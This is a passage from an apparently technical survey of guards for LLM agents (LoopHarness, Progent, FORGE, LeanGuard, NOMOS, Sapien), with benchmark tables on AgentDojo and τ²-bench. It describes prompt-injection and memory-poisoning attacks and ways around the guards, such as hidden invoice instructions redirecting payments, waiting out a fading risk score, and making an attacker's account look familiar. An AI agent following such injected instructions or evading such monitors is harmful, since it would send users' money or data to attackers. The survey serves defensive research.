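Ξᵢ is the score after run i, and rᵢ is the strongest evidence of an attack in that run. The factor γᵢ determines how much of the old score remains. It is normally below 1, so the score fades. Once LoopHarness detects a definite violation of its rules, such as a forged source or altered memory, γᵢ becomes 1 for the rest of the session, so the score can no longer fall. Wu and colleagues call this a latch.

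The score does not account for how consequential an action is or how unsure the checking model was, because otherwise an authorised deletion could restrict the agent's later work.

Without the latch, an attacker only has to wait. Let ρ be the score after the initial warning and θ the level at which the governor blocks a job. The job becomes possible again after

k = ⌊log(ρ/θ) / log(1/γ)⌋ + 1

runs, where the brackets mean rounding down. With ρ = 0.8, θ = 0.5 and γ = 0.7, the score is 0.56 after one quiet run and 0.392 after two, so the attacker waits two runs. Raising γ to 0.99 extends the wait to 47 runs, which is still short for an agent that works for months.

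Wu and colleagues tested this with 200 attack sessions for each combination of score and waiting time. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

| Quiet runs before the attack | Score resets every run | Score fades | Score latches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 95.5% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 97.5% | 97.5% | 0.0% |

The latch has two weaknesses. Strong evidence that breaks no definite rule still fades, so an attacker who avoids those rules can wait for it to fade. An attacker who only wants to cause disruption can also trip the latch deliberately. When Wu and colleagues tried this, the agent with LoopHarness did not complete all its jobs in any session, while with SafeHarness alone it always did. None of those sessions recorded a forced halt, so the operator might not have received an alert. Wu and colleagues recommend letting an authorised person clear the score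 for a particular purpose, but the version they tested does not allow this.

### A limit on the damage

Wu and colleagues also prove a limit on unauthorised actions that nobody can undo, such as payments. If U is the number of such actions in a session, its expected value satisfies

E[U] ≤ B + m − 1 + m/δ.

- B is the number of suspicious irreversible actions at which the governor halts the session.
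- m is the most irreversible actions the agent can take in one run.
- δ is the minimum probability that the arbiter detects a run containing an unauthorised action that the fixed rules accept.

The number of runs does not appear, so a longer session doesn't raise the limit.

The first part, B + m − 1, covers actions that fail the fixed authorization rules. These rules check for a valid permission token, an action within scope, a job from a source with authority, and a goal that covers the job. The count of failing actions is at most B − 1 when the governor lets the session continue, and at most m more actions can happen before it checks again. This argument doesn't rely on a model, so it holds even if the attacker controls the checking model.

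The second part, m/δ, covers unauthorised actions that satisfy all the rules, and it depends on the arbiter. For example, with B = 3, m = 2 and δ = 0.5, the overall limit is 4 + 4 = 8 actions. If δ is only 0.05, the limit is 44. Even a limit that doesn't grow may be too high, since eight wrong payments could ruin a small firm.

The invoice assistant's poisoned payment could easily fall into the second part. If the operator has authorised payments to approved suppliers without specifying their accounts, the payment breaks no rule. Listing the permitted account numbers would move it into the first part, which doesn't rely on a model's judgement.

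Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, give another reason to use a fixed count. They simulated a human reviewer who caught 90% of bad requests and never tired. With no other guard, a compromised model still got a severe action approved in 92.6% of sessions, because it could keep submitting requests. An automatic refusal after a set number of requests restored a limit.

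### Tests on Agent-SafetyBench

The main test used 200 harmless tasks from Agent-SafetyBench, a collection of simulated environments for testing agents. It ran each of five attacks in 200 sessions of ten runs each. LoopHarness let one attack through in the 1,000 sessions.

These attacks contained no hostile text. The agent performed an ordinary task that was a violation only because of a record elsewhere, for example one showing that the agent had already completed the task and should not repeat it. This is why attacks succeeded 97.6% of the time without any defence, almost the same rate at which the agent completed the clean tasks (97.4%). SafeHarness alone made no difference because it did not keep the records needed to recognise the violations. The baseline figures therefore do not measure how easily an attacker can fool the model.

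Wu and colleagues also removed one part of LoopHarness at a time:

| Attack | Part removed | Success with all parts | Success without that part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rejected job returns with an old authorization | Intake monitor | 0.0% | 97.5% |
| Somebody alters a stored policy after a crash | Memory guard | 0.0% | 96.0% |
| The claimed outcome contradicts the tool record | Arbiter | 0.0% | 97.5% |
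| A risky job arrives after a quiet period | Risk score | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| A completed job arrives again | Governor | 0.5% | 97.0% |

Each part clearly performs its own function. Removing the governor also let the delayed attack through, because the risk score can block a job only through the governor. But every attack was paired with the rule that forbids it, so these tests have the same limitation as testing the Containment Gap validator on a note that matched its patterns. The memory attack altered text on disk and left the old tags in place, which a keyed hash detects by design. The tests did not include a false note that the agent had saved normally.

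A second set of attacks, on tasks that Wu and colleagues had not used for tuning, came closer to that. It included hostile content split across several memories and a low-trust policy relabelled as trusted. None of the 485 attack sessions succeeded at any of the three session lengths, compared with up to 6.2% for SafeHarness alone.

LoopHarness was also tested against 18 attack variants designed with full knowledge of it, which differed in how well they hid, how they were spaced out and which channel they used. None achieved its final goal. The defence responded to at least 51% of attempts for every variant, or at least 39% when the same model did both the work and the checking. The variants came from a fixed grid, so they were a weaker test than an attacker that keeps searching, such as AutoDojo's.

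All the main results come from one set of models, with DeepSeek's chat model as the agent, and one random seed.

### Model calls and time

The arbiter makes at most one model call per run, and the governor limits how many of these calls go to the more expensive checking model. In ten-run sessions, the whole system averaged 1.52 expensive calls, compared with 1.92 for SafeHarness alone. The reduction probably comes from stopping attacked sessions early. Wu and colleagues do not report the number of cheaper calls or any timings.

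*Authenticated Workflows* (2026) gives a rough idea of the missing times. In its measurements, adding to a hash chain took less than 15 microseconds, while a check by a language model took 150 to 500 milliseconds. At that rate, ten arbiter calls would add 1.5 to 5 seconds to a ten-run session. LoopHarness rechecks its log at every run, so hashing time grows with the agent's memory, but rechecking even 10,000 entries would take only about 0.15 seconds at the measured hashing speed.

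### What the guarantees assume

An attacker who obtains the memory log's key can write a false history with valid tags, so the key must be stored where the agent can't read it. This is harder to ensure for a coding agent with a command line than for an assistant with three fixed tools. The checkpoints also need protection, because an attacker who deletes recent ones could present an older log as current.

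Signed memory protects only against attacks that go through the memory store. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) points out that a forged tool result can carry the same false authority without passing through it.

The limit on damage assumes that every irreversible action goes through a gate that counts it. The experiments with guardscope showed how easily an action can bypass such a gate. If a background process sends money, LoopHarness will not count the payment.

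The detection rate δ is the hardest assumption to verify. It has to hold for every possible history, including one where the attacker has found wording that always deceives the arbiter, which makes δ zero and the second part of the limit infinite. Wu and colleagues warn that the 51% from their adaptive tests does not estimate δ, because it covers all attempted attacks and not just the unauthorised actions that satisfy the rules.

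Finally, the risk record lasts only one session. The published algorithm resets the score and counters to zero when a new session begins, although the memory log continues. An attacker who can wait for the operator to set a new goal would therefore start again with a risk score of zero.

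## Progent: rules on tool names and arguments

Progent is a policy gate that checks a tool's arguments as well as its name, so a developer can allow payments to one account and refuse all others. The Containment Gap gate can't do this. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) report in *Progent* that attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 39.9% of the time without the gate and 1.0% with it.

Progent applies its rules in ordinary code, without calling a language model. In those tests, however, a language model wrote the rules for each task, so Progent could correctly enforce a rule that was itself wrong.

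### How the gate applies its rules

A Progent rule has five parts: an effect (allow or forbid), a tool name, conditions on the tool's arguments, a fallback and a priority number. Conditions can compare numbers, look a value up in a list or match a text pattern. When the agent proposes a tool call, Progent takes these steps:

1. It selects the rules for that tool.
2. It sorts them by priority, highest first. If two rules have equal priority, forbid rules come before allow rules.
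3. It tests the call's arguments against each rule in turn. The first rule whose conditions hold decides whether the call goes ahead.
4. If no rule's conditions hold, it refuses the call.

After a refusal, the fallback can end the run, ask the user what to do or return a message to the agent. Shi and colleagues normally use a message that gives the reason and repeats the user's task, so the agent can try again. AgentSpec, a rule language that appeared shortly before Progent, can similarly stop the agent, ask the user or substitute a different action, according to *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026).

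### Two transfers through a small policy

Suppose the user tells the invoice assistant to read a supplier's March bill and pay $480 to account 4471. A policy for the task might look like this, in a simplified form of Progent's notation:

```
forbid send_money when 1000 < amount
       fallback: ask the user         priority 2
allow  send_money when recipient == "4471"
       fallback: return a message     priority 1
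allow  read_file  when path == "march-bill.txt"
       fallback: return a message     priority 1
```

The assistant reads the bill and proposes a payment of $480 to 4471. Progent first tests the forbid rule, which doesn't apply because the amount is under $1,000. The recipient satisfies the allow rule for payments, so the payment goes through.

Suppose an attacker has hidden an instruction in the bill to pay account 9023 instead, and the model follows it. Neither the forbid rule nor the allow rule applies, so Progent refuses the payment and returns a message. The agent can then propose the correct payment. Progent never reads the bill, so the attacker gains nothing by rewording the instruction.

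A $4,000 payment to 4471 satisfies the conditions of both payment rules, and Progent asks the user because the forbid rule has the higher priority. If a developer gave the allow rule priority 3 by mistake, Progent would allow the payment without asking. Progent includes a tool that warns about such overlaps. It uses Z3, a solver that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once.

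The conditions refer only to the current call, so the policy would let the agent pay the $480 bill ten times. A developer could prevent this with an update rule that withdraws permission after the first payment.

### When the policy has to change

The user often doesn't supply every detail at the start. If the request is "pay the supplier", the policy can't specify the account until the agent has looked it up. Other tasks need wider permissions as they go on. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, an agent collecting employees' hobbies from Slack finds a link to a blog and needs permission to open it.

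The revised version of Progent uses the solver to separate these two kinds of change. Let A be the set of tool calls that the current policy allows, and A′ the set that the proposed policy allows. The update is a narrowing if

A′ ⊆ A,

meaning that every call the new policy allows was already allowed. Progent applies a narrowing automatically. Any other update is an expansion and needs approval. For example, replacing "any recipient" with "4471" is a narrowing, while adding 9023 to a policy that names only 4471 is an expansion. In Shi and colleagues' tests, only 6% of updates were expansions, so a person who reviewed them would have had fairly little to do.

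This check prevents unapproved growth in permissions, but it doesn't verify that a narrowing is correct. Suppose the invoice assistant's memory contains the false account number 9023, the user hasn't named an account, and the first policy allows any recipient. If the model that manages the policy relies on that memory, it will restrict payments to 9023. Narrowing needs no approval, so the gate would then block payments to the real account. Shi and colleagues avoid this in their banking example by taking the account number from a lookup tool that the developer trusts.

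### Who writes the policy

A person can write rules that apply to every task, such as a ban on deleting a database. Shi and colleagues tested such a ban on an agent that works with health records. The attack poisoned the agent's knowledge base to make the agent delete the records, and the ban reduced the attack's success rate to zero. The false entries remained in the knowledge base but could no longer cause the deletion.

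Writing rules by hand takes work for each new agent. The policies released with Progent cover the four AgentDojo agents, so *Agent-Sentry* (2026) had to supply its own for three others, which handled GitHub, shopping and everyday tasks. If a policy omits a tool the agent needs, legitimate calls are blocked, and a condition that is too loose can let an attack through.

The alternative is to have a model write a policy from the user's request before the agent reads anything from outside, so injected text can't influence the first version of the policy. In the paper's original version, Shi and colleagues told the model to restrict an argument only when the request contained explicit information about it. This avoids guesses, but it leaves the recipient unrestricted if the user gives only a name.

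Policy updates are riskier because an attacker who controls a tool call's result can try to influence them. After each tool call, a model decides, without seeing the result, whether it might justify a change. If so, a second model call reads the result and rewrites the policy. The table shows attack success on AgentDojo's banking tasks in the original version, before Shi and colleagues added the solver's check on expansions. The agent itself ran on GPT-4o throughout.

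| Model managing the policy | First policy only | With updates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.7% | 2.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.3% | 4.2% |
| o3-mini | 4.2% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.6% | 11.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.1% | 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3.5% | 21.5% |

Updates improved results with two models and worsened them with the other four. But with GPT-4o managing the policy, turning updates off reduced the share of ordinary Slack tasks the agent completed from 90% to 62%.

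In the revised version, overall attack success stayed below 5% with every policy model tested. It fell to zero when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, though a careless reviewer can still approve a bad expansion. The most secure automatic setting refused all expansions.

### Results on AgentDojo

In the main test, Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o both to run the agent and to manage the policy. To imitate a user who pays little attention to security, they added no handwritten restrictions on sensitive tools and automatically approved every expansion of the policy. The table shows the revised results, with the completion rates that Singh and Srinivasa quote.

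| Measure | No defence | Progent |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| Tasks completed, no attack | 79.4% | 76.3% |
| Tasks completed, under attack | 54.0% | 61.3% |

The drop in benign utility equals three of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, which could easily be chance. Agents completed more tasks under attack with Progent, probably because an agent that follows an injected instruction often abandons the user's task, and a refused tool call can lead it to resume that task.

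The average combines gains and losses, however. In the original version's results, completion under attack rose from 36% to 60% in the workspace setting but fell from 79% to 68% in banking and from 65% to 59% in Slack. The banking figure is probably more relevant to a firm that wants a gate for payments.

Progent did nearly as well on ASB, a benchmark in which the attacker can add a malicious tool to the agent's set. It cut attack success from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones, so the model writing the policy had little basis for telling them apart. Handwritten rules brought the rate to zero, because a person who knows which tools are genuine can list them.

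Shi and colleagues also attached Progent to LangChain, the OpenAI Agents SDK and the coding agent OpenHands, and attack success was around 1% with each. Developers can add Progent to an agent's code or run it as a proxy between the agent and its tool servers. The proxy requires no changes to the agent, but it can't check calls to built-in tools that don't go through those servers.

### Allowlists, argument rules and information flow

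Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues built FORGE, a monitor that can enforce rules about an action's history (*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, 2026). It records each message, tool call and result, along with the earlier events that may have influenced it. Developers write policies in Datalog, a logic language originally designed for databases. For example, a rule can block an outgoing email if both an untrusted document and a secret file may have influenced it. Progent and AgentSpec cannot express that kind of dependency.

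Palumbo and colleagues used AgentDojo with a GPT-4o agent to compare three kinds of restriction:

- **Tool allowlist.** A model reads the user's request and chooses which tools the agent may use. Nothing checks the arguments.
- **Argument-level provenance.** FORGE's own policy checks that the user asked for this kind of action and that important values, such as a payment's recipient, come from the user's request or another trusted source.
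- **Information flow.** A policy taken from an earlier system, FIDES, refuses any consequential action once the agent's context contains untrusted content. It also stops confidential data from going to unauthorised destinations.

Suppose the user gives the invoice assistant an account number and the assistant then opens an untrusted email. The allowlist would permit a payment to any account. The provenance policy would permit a payment only to an account from a trusted source, such as the one the user gave. The FIDES policy would refuse even that payment, because the email is now in the context.

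The table shows the results. All four setups also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which reduces attacks by itself.

| Restriction | Attacks succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Mean time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% | 5.93 s |
| Tool allowlist | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% | 6.40 s |
| FORGE provenance policy | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% | 7.70 s |
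| FIDES policy, run in FORGE | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% | 10.18 s |

The difference between 0.9% and 0.6% doesn't mean that the FIDES policy is safer, because AgentDojo counts attempts at one of its Slack attacks as successes even if the gate blocks them. When Palumbo and colleagues excluded these blocked attempts, the rates were 0.2% for provenance and 0.3% for FIDES. All the remaining successes came from a single travel attack, which a gate on tool calls can't stop because the agent recommends the attacker's hotel in its final answer.

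The two policies were therefore about equally secure, but the agent completed nearly twice as many ordinary tasks with the provenance policy. The provenance policy blocked at least one call in 151 of 485 harmless runs, compared with 287 for FIDES. The agent still finished the task in 36 of those 151 runs, but in only 10 of the 287. The test may be unfair to the full FIDES system, which can also hide untrusted tool results from the planning model.

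Even the provenance policy reduced benign utility by 21 percentage points, compared with three for Progent. The two studies aren't directly comparable, since attacks succeeded against their undefended agents at different rates. But the gap also reflects a difference in design, because Progent's policy model tailors the rules to each task, while FORGE requires a policy fixed in advance. Palumbo and colleagues accept less flexibility because nothing guarantees that a policy written by a model during the task matches what the user wants.

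Fixed rules can get complicated when the user doesn't name a target directly. If the user asks the agent to delete the largest file, no trusted source contains that file's name. FORGE's policy independently finds the largest file in the listing and compares it with the agent's choice. It had no such rule for a hotel request that combined a price limit with the highest rating. Without the repeated prompts, three attacked runs booked the wrong hotel.

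### Checking time and model time

Shi and colleagues do not report running times for Progent. Applying its rules should take very little time, since it involves only a few comparisons. FORGE does more work per decision, and with 32 agents running at once, its median time was 0.19 milliseconds measured at the monitor and 0.72 milliseconds measured from the agent.

Writing and updating the policy takes much longer because it requires model calls. Under the original design, a task with ten tool calls needs 11 to 21 extra model calls: one to write the first policy, ten to decide whether to update it, and up to ten to make the updates. If each call takes 100 to 1,000 milliseconds, as Ouyang and Hou assumed, these calls would add 1.1 to 21 seconds and use extra tokens. A policy that a person writes in advance needs none of these calls.

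Refusals also take time, because the agent has to work out another step. FORGE's provenance policy raised the median run time on AgentDojo by about 6% but the mean by 30%, so most runs were hardly affected while some became much slower.

### Harm that the rules permit

A rule on a payment's recipient or an email's address doesn't restrict what else the call contains. Singh and Srinivasa tested a coding agent that had to upload a status report to an approved service. Injected text contained an instruction to include a secret in the upload. A sandbox with no network access blocked both the leak and the report. When the researchers let approved requests through, the service received the secret as well as the report.

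They then also tried checking the content. A rule that required an exact text blocked both attacks in a small test, but it also rejected two harmless reports with different formatting. A version that ignored formatting differences accepted both reports and still blocked the attacks. Progent can place similar conditions on an argument, but they are hard to write for an email whose wording nobody knows in advance.

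Another difficult case is a request to follow a document, for example to pay a bill as the file describes. If an attacker has changed the file, the payment matches both the request and the document. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) treats such payments as a limit shared by defences that track information flow. Progent faces the same problem. Its original instructions for updating policies let the model add permissions based on a document that the user had asked the agent to follow.

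### Fixed attacks and adaptive ones

AgentDojo's standard attacks are not adapted to the defence being tested. Earlier defences also looked strong on such tests, but Nasr and colleagues then attacked twelve of them with methods adapted to each. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) reports that these attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

Policy gates have an advantage over many of those defences. If a policy is sound and fixed before the attack, even an attacker who knows every rule can only make the agent take actions the policy permits.

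That argument is weaker when a model chooses the policy. *Only What You've Signed up For* reports that adaptive attacks got past model-chosen policies in about 10% of banking scenarios, but in none of the scenarios in the other three AgentDojo settings. Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested three adaptive attacks on the original version's policy updates. The most effective attack raised the attack success rate from 2.2% to 4.0% overall and from 2.8% to 12.5% in banking. Banking may be harder to protect because the agent often has to take payment details from a file.

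An independent retest ran Progent on AgentDojo with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that Shi and colleagues had not used. Averaged over three runs, the gate reduced the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. One handwritten adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time.

This is useful confirmation that Progent works outside its developers' own tests, but it is weak evidence about how Progent would fare against a determined attacker. An attacker who knew about the gate could still use the standard attack, so the lower figure for the adaptive attack mainly suggests that this adaptive attack was weak. A small model may also fail to carry out complicated instructions that a stronger one would follow. The retest did not include an attack that uses the model's internal calculations to search automatically for better wording.

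The AutoDojo comparison is somewhat stronger evidence, because Progent remained effective even though the attacker kept revising its attempts. Neither test measures how often a persistent attacker could get a model to write a bad rule. This risk matters most for agents that update their own policies while they work.

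## LeanGuard, NOMOS and Sapien: gates built from written policies

Many companies have written rules for their staff, such as which bookings a customer can change and where a refund may go. LeanGuard and NOMOS turn these rules into policy gates. In LeanGuard, people review the rules, and a machine-checked proof shows that the gate applies them correctly. NOMOS uses a language model to extract the rules and ordinary code to screen them for defects. Sapien instead generates a policy for each user request, with rules that can depend on what the agent has already done.

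In customer-service tests, LeanGuard let no forbidden call through, and NOMOS cut the share of the agent's changes that violated an airline's policy from 66% to 3%. But a gate can perfectly enforce a rule that misstates the company's written policy, and this happened in the tests.

### From a sentence to a check

In τ²-bench (tau-squared-bench), an agent serves simulated customers of an airline, a shop or a telecoms company and has to follow a written policy. One sentence in the airline's policy is "Basic economy flights cannot be modified." Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, describe how it becomes a rule:

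1. A program splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model matches this clause to a condition from a fixed list, "the cabin is basic economy", and to the tool that updates a reservation's flights.
3. A program confirms that the tool exists and that it takes the reservation number, which the condition needs.
4. The gate loads the rule, with the original sentence kept beside it for auditors.

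When the agent proposes a change, the gate finds the cabin class in the results of earlier tool calls and blocks the change if the class is basic economy. It ignores anything the agent has claimed.

This rule blocks upgrades that the airline permits, although it looks like a faithful translation. The same tool also changes the cabin class, and another clause lets basic economy passengers upgrade if they keep the same flights. Yu and colleagues examined 15 of the rule's refusals, all of attempts to change only the cabin, and found that at least four were wrong. Their hand-written reference rules contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets didn't reveal it.

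A proof can show that the gate blocks a call whenever the rule's condition holds, but not that the condition matches the English sentence in the policy, because that sentence isn't a formal statement. Someone has to judge the match, preferably by trying cases such as a cabin upgrade on a basic economy ticket.

Sometimes a policy sentence has two reasonable meanings. The airline's agent must "obtain explicit user confirmation" before it changes a booking. If a customer says yes to a list of three changes, that confirmation might cover all three, or the agent might have to ask again before each one. With no guard, 66.3% of the agent's changes broke the policy on the stricter reading and 36.8% on the looser one.

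### LeanGuard: a proof about the gate

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) expresses τ²-bench's policies in Lean 4, a programming language and proof checker that was also used to check PerMIT's theorems. A language model drafted the rules, and people reviewed and corrected them. The final version has 45 rules for 43 tools, in 583 lines of code.

A permit places a call in an authorised class, a requirement adds a condition, and a forbid blocks a call outright. LeanGuard's decision on a proposed call c is

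allow(c) ⇔ (some permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no forbid holds) ∧ (no check ends in an error).

The last condition prevents missing data from being treated as permission. For example, if a rule blocks refunds on disputed orders and an order's status is missing, LeanGuard refuses the refund. Code that treated "missing" as "not disputed" would allow it.

Suppose a customer wants to exchange an item for a more expensive one, and a note hidden in a tool result contains an instruction to charge the difference to an attacker's gift card. The exchange then goes through these steps:

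1. The agent proposes the exchange with the attacker's card.
2. LeanGuard reads the shop's database and its own journal of earlier events. Text in tool results doesn't count as evidence, so the note can't establish that the customer agreed.
3. Two requirements fail, because the card is not on the customer's account and the customer has not confirmed the exchange.
4. LeanGuard refuses the call and returns the names of the failed rules, with a hint in plain English.
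5. The agent asks the customer and proposes a corrected exchange. The customer's confirmation covers only that exact exchange and works once.
6. LeanGuard records the call in its journal before running the tool, so the agent can't repeat the exchange while the outcome is unknown.

Rules can also refer to the journal. For example, a rule can require that the agent looked up this order earlier, or that a condition has held ever since a certain event.

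LeanGuard's main theorem is that, for any policy and history, the gate allows a call only if it satisfies the policy's formal meaning. The theorem assumes that the facts from the database are accurate and that every consequential call goes through the gate. It doesn't cover the step that turns a conversation into a record of consent. In the tests, a model performed that step and made mistakes, such as recording an approval without the customer's payment limit.

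### What LeanGuard changed in the tests

Sankar and colleagues ran five Qwen models, with 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters, on 278 tasks in each setting.

| Measure | No guard | Refusal only | Refusal with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls that took effect | At least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| All tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Retail tasks completed | 73.9% | 65.3% | 66.0% |
| Calls blocked | – | 983 | 719 |
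| Refused actions later completed properly | – | 34 | 48 |

The zeros follow from the design, because the same Lean policy determines which calls count as forbidden and which calls run. The 33 forbidden calls came from 28 of the 1,390 unguarded runs, or 2%. The true number may be higher, since Sankar and colleagues couldn't tell from recordings of those runs whether the customer had consented.

With feedback, the fall in completed tasks was not statistically significant (p = 0.21), but the result is compatible with a true loss of more than four percentage points. Completion fell in retail and rose slightly in airline and telecoms. One possible cause of the loss is a rule against modifying an order more than once, which is stricter than the benchmark's own policy and applied to 158 of the blocked calls.

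A language model acting as judge still flagged a breach of the written policy in 6.5% of the runs with feedback, compared with 9.7% of unguarded runs. Some of these were the judge's errors. Others involved parts of the policy that had no Lean rule, such as when to transfer a customer to a human.

Sankar and colleagues also tested prompt injection on DTap, a set of simulated applications. With LeanGuard, the success rate of indirect injections fell from 22.3% to 3.8%, and that of direct attacks, which come in the user's own messages, fell from 57.9% to 5.9%. However, the agent had permission only to read, so the share of ordinary tasks it completed fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. The results were more encouraging in telecoms, where ordinary tasks rarely needed to change anything. The agent completed 75% of them with or without the guard, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to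 2.4%.

In the 289 attacks that still succeeded, LeanGuard allowed no tool call that changed anything. The harm was in the agent's reply, for example a false bill amount or a manipulated diagnosis.

### Repairing a refused refund

The shop's policy allows a refund to the original payment method or to a gift card. If the agent proposes a different credit card, the model can work out the correction from feedback, or LeanGuard can search for a corrected call without using the model.

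Let x be the refused arguments. The search looks for new arguments x′ such that

EditOK(x, x′) and allow(x′).

EditOK, written in advance, defines which edits preserve the user's intent. The search tries up to 32 candidates in order of preference and returns the first that it can prove the policy allows. For the refund, it would try the order's original payment method. MemLineage's authority repair also replaces a bad value, but it takes the replacement from a trusted record and does not prove that the policy allows it.

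Sankar and colleagues ran the search on 1,613 recorded refusals, of which only 252 were caused by argument values. Most of the other refused calls needed an earlier step, the customer's approval or a different tool, or could not go ahead at all. The search repaired 88 of the 252, with a median time of two milliseconds per refusal.

Refunds account for most of that success. The search repaired 64 of 65 refused returns but only 24 of the other 187 calls, or 13%. It works well when the policy leaves an obvious alternative, but a booking with several faults may not have one.

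The agents never received these repairs, so the repairs' effect on live work is unknown. In 22 cases the agent later made the repaired call by itself, and 16 of those tasks succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66. This suggests that many of the repairs were sensible, although an agent that finds the right correction may also be doing better overall. The proof covers only what the policy permits, and a customer whose original card has expired may not want a permitted refund to that card.

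### NOMOS: screening the rules a model extracts

A model that extracts rules from a document can produce some that make the agent useless. The shop's policy requires the agent to authenticate each customer at the start of a conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so the agent could never have served anyone.

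NOMOS catches this without understanding the sentence. Let T be the set of tools that a rule blocks, and E the set of tools that can satisfy its condition. NOMOS replaces T with

T \ E,

which removes the two lookup tools and keeps the rest of the rule. Other checks drop a rule from any tool that lacks the information its condition needs, and remove demands for confirmation from tools that only read data.

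Yu and colleagues ran the extraction five times with Gemma, a 26-billion-parameter open model, and kept the rules that appeared in most runs. The airline's 79 candidate rules came down to ten, and the shop's 53 to five. Many of the discarded candidates were duplicates, but 37% of the airline's and 13% of the shop's had a structural defect. In a separate test with all the checks switched off, eight of 14 airline rules and three of five shop rules could not work. The checks examine each rule separately, so two sound rules can still block each other.

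They also can't detect a rule with the wrong meaning. One telecoms clause requires the agent to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment, but the model turned it into a ban on requesting payment while a bill is overdue. This rule reverses the policy but has no structural defect. NOMOS caught the error by replaying old conversations. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in the successful ones. The replay flags a rule if it would refuse at least 90% of the calls to a tool in successful conversations. No airline rule reached that level, so the replay missed the mistake about basic economy.

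Yu and colleagues measured violations with separate hand-written rules, so these results are more informative than LeanGuard's zeros. With NOMOS, violations fell from 66.3% to 2.6% of the agent's changes in the airline tasks, and from 30.8% to 6.9% in retail. On the looser reading of "confirmation", they fell from 36.8% to 2.6% in airline and from 13.6% to 5.3% in retail.

The airline agent also made fewer changes, 116 instead of 353, yet its chance of completing the same task three times out of three rose from 23% to 37%. In retail, the share of tasks completed fell from 52.4% to 50.2%, which could be due to chance.

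Of the 40 violations that remained in retail, 21 broke one of two clauses that had never become rules. One of these clauses covers where refunds may go, so an agent behind this gate could send a refund to the wrong card. LeanGuard would block that refund.

NOMOS makes each decision in about three microseconds, with no model call. Airline conversations averaged 21.3 seconds with the gate and 20.1 without it. When Yu and colleagues had a language model review each change instead, the average was 37.1 seconds.

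### Accounts the user never named

AgentDojo has no company policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote a one-page policy for each of its four settings. The banking policy allows payments only to someone the user has named or someone already in the transaction history. In the other settings, most rules require the user to have named the target of an action, such as a channel, a web address or a hotel.

| Setting | Attacks succeeded, no guard | Attacks succeeded, NOMOS | Ordinary tasks completed, no guard | Ordinary tasks completed, NOMOS |
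|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Slack | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Workspace | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |

The Slack agent became almost useless because its job is to act on things it finds. A user might ask it to summarise an article that a colleague posted and send the summary to the team. The user hasn't named the article's address, so the gate treats it like one planted by an attacker. Most banking tasks involve a named or familiar payee, so the same kind of rule reduces usefulness much less there.

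The banking score of zero also does not reflect the money the user lost in eight of 288 attacked runs. In each, the agent responded to the injected instruction by paying somebody already in the transaction history. AgentDojo did not count these runs as successful attacks because the attacker received nothing.

An attacker might exploit the history rule more directly by sending the firm a small payment from account 9023. That could make the account familiar, and the gate would then let the invoice assistant pay it. The tests did not cover this because AgentDojo's attacks can't create transactions.

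With the same model and banking tasks, Progent let 5.6% of attacks through and completed 62.5% of ordinary tasks. Twelve of the 16 successful attacks came from two user requests to pay a bill that didn't name the account, so Progent had no account to restrict the payment to. NOMOS stopped those attacks, but it also refused a genuine payment when the account number appeared only in the bill. One travel attack got past NOMOS because the written policy was poorly translated into a rule. The policy required the user to have requested the calendar event's title and participants, but the compiled rule checked only whether the user had asked for some kind of change.

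### Sapien: rules that remember earlier calls

Progent's example policy would let an agent pay the same bill ten times, and refunds have the same problem. If a customer is owed $60 for order 1187, a $60 refund looks harmless on its own, but two of them pay the customer twice.

Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, present a gate, developed mainly at Google, whose policies describe permitted sequences of calls. Its policy for this refund might look like this, in simplified form:

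```
get_order(id="1187")@order
  . refund(id="1187", amount=PREDICATE(equals_order_total))
```

The dot means "then", and "@order" saves the result of the lookup. At first, Sapien permits only the lookup. The agent may then make a refund, but only if the amount equals the total in the saved result. A successful refund completes the sequence, so Sapien refuses a second one. The policy language can also express repetition, a choice between calls, and separate tasks whose steps may interleave.

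In Sapien, as in Progent, a language model writes the policy before the agent reads anything from outside. For some requests, such as "do the tasks on my to-do list", the steps can't be specified in advance, so Sapien leaves a gap in the policy and fills it after the agent has read the list. Anyone who can edit the list can therefore influence the policy. Tiffany and colleagues accept this because the user has chosen to delegate those decisions to the list.

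The policy can use a language model to answer yes-or-no questions about conditions that code can't test, such as whether an email accurately summarises a document. If an attacker fools that model, the policy's other rules still apply.

### Assuming the agent is already hijacked

An attack can fail because the model ignores it or because the guard blocks it, and most tests of guards don't separate the two. Tiffany and colleagues ruled out the first explanation by assuming that the attacker controls the agent completely. They asked whether any sequence of calls that the policy allows would achieve the attacker's goal. They also assumed that every yes-or-no check by a model gives the answer the attacker wants.

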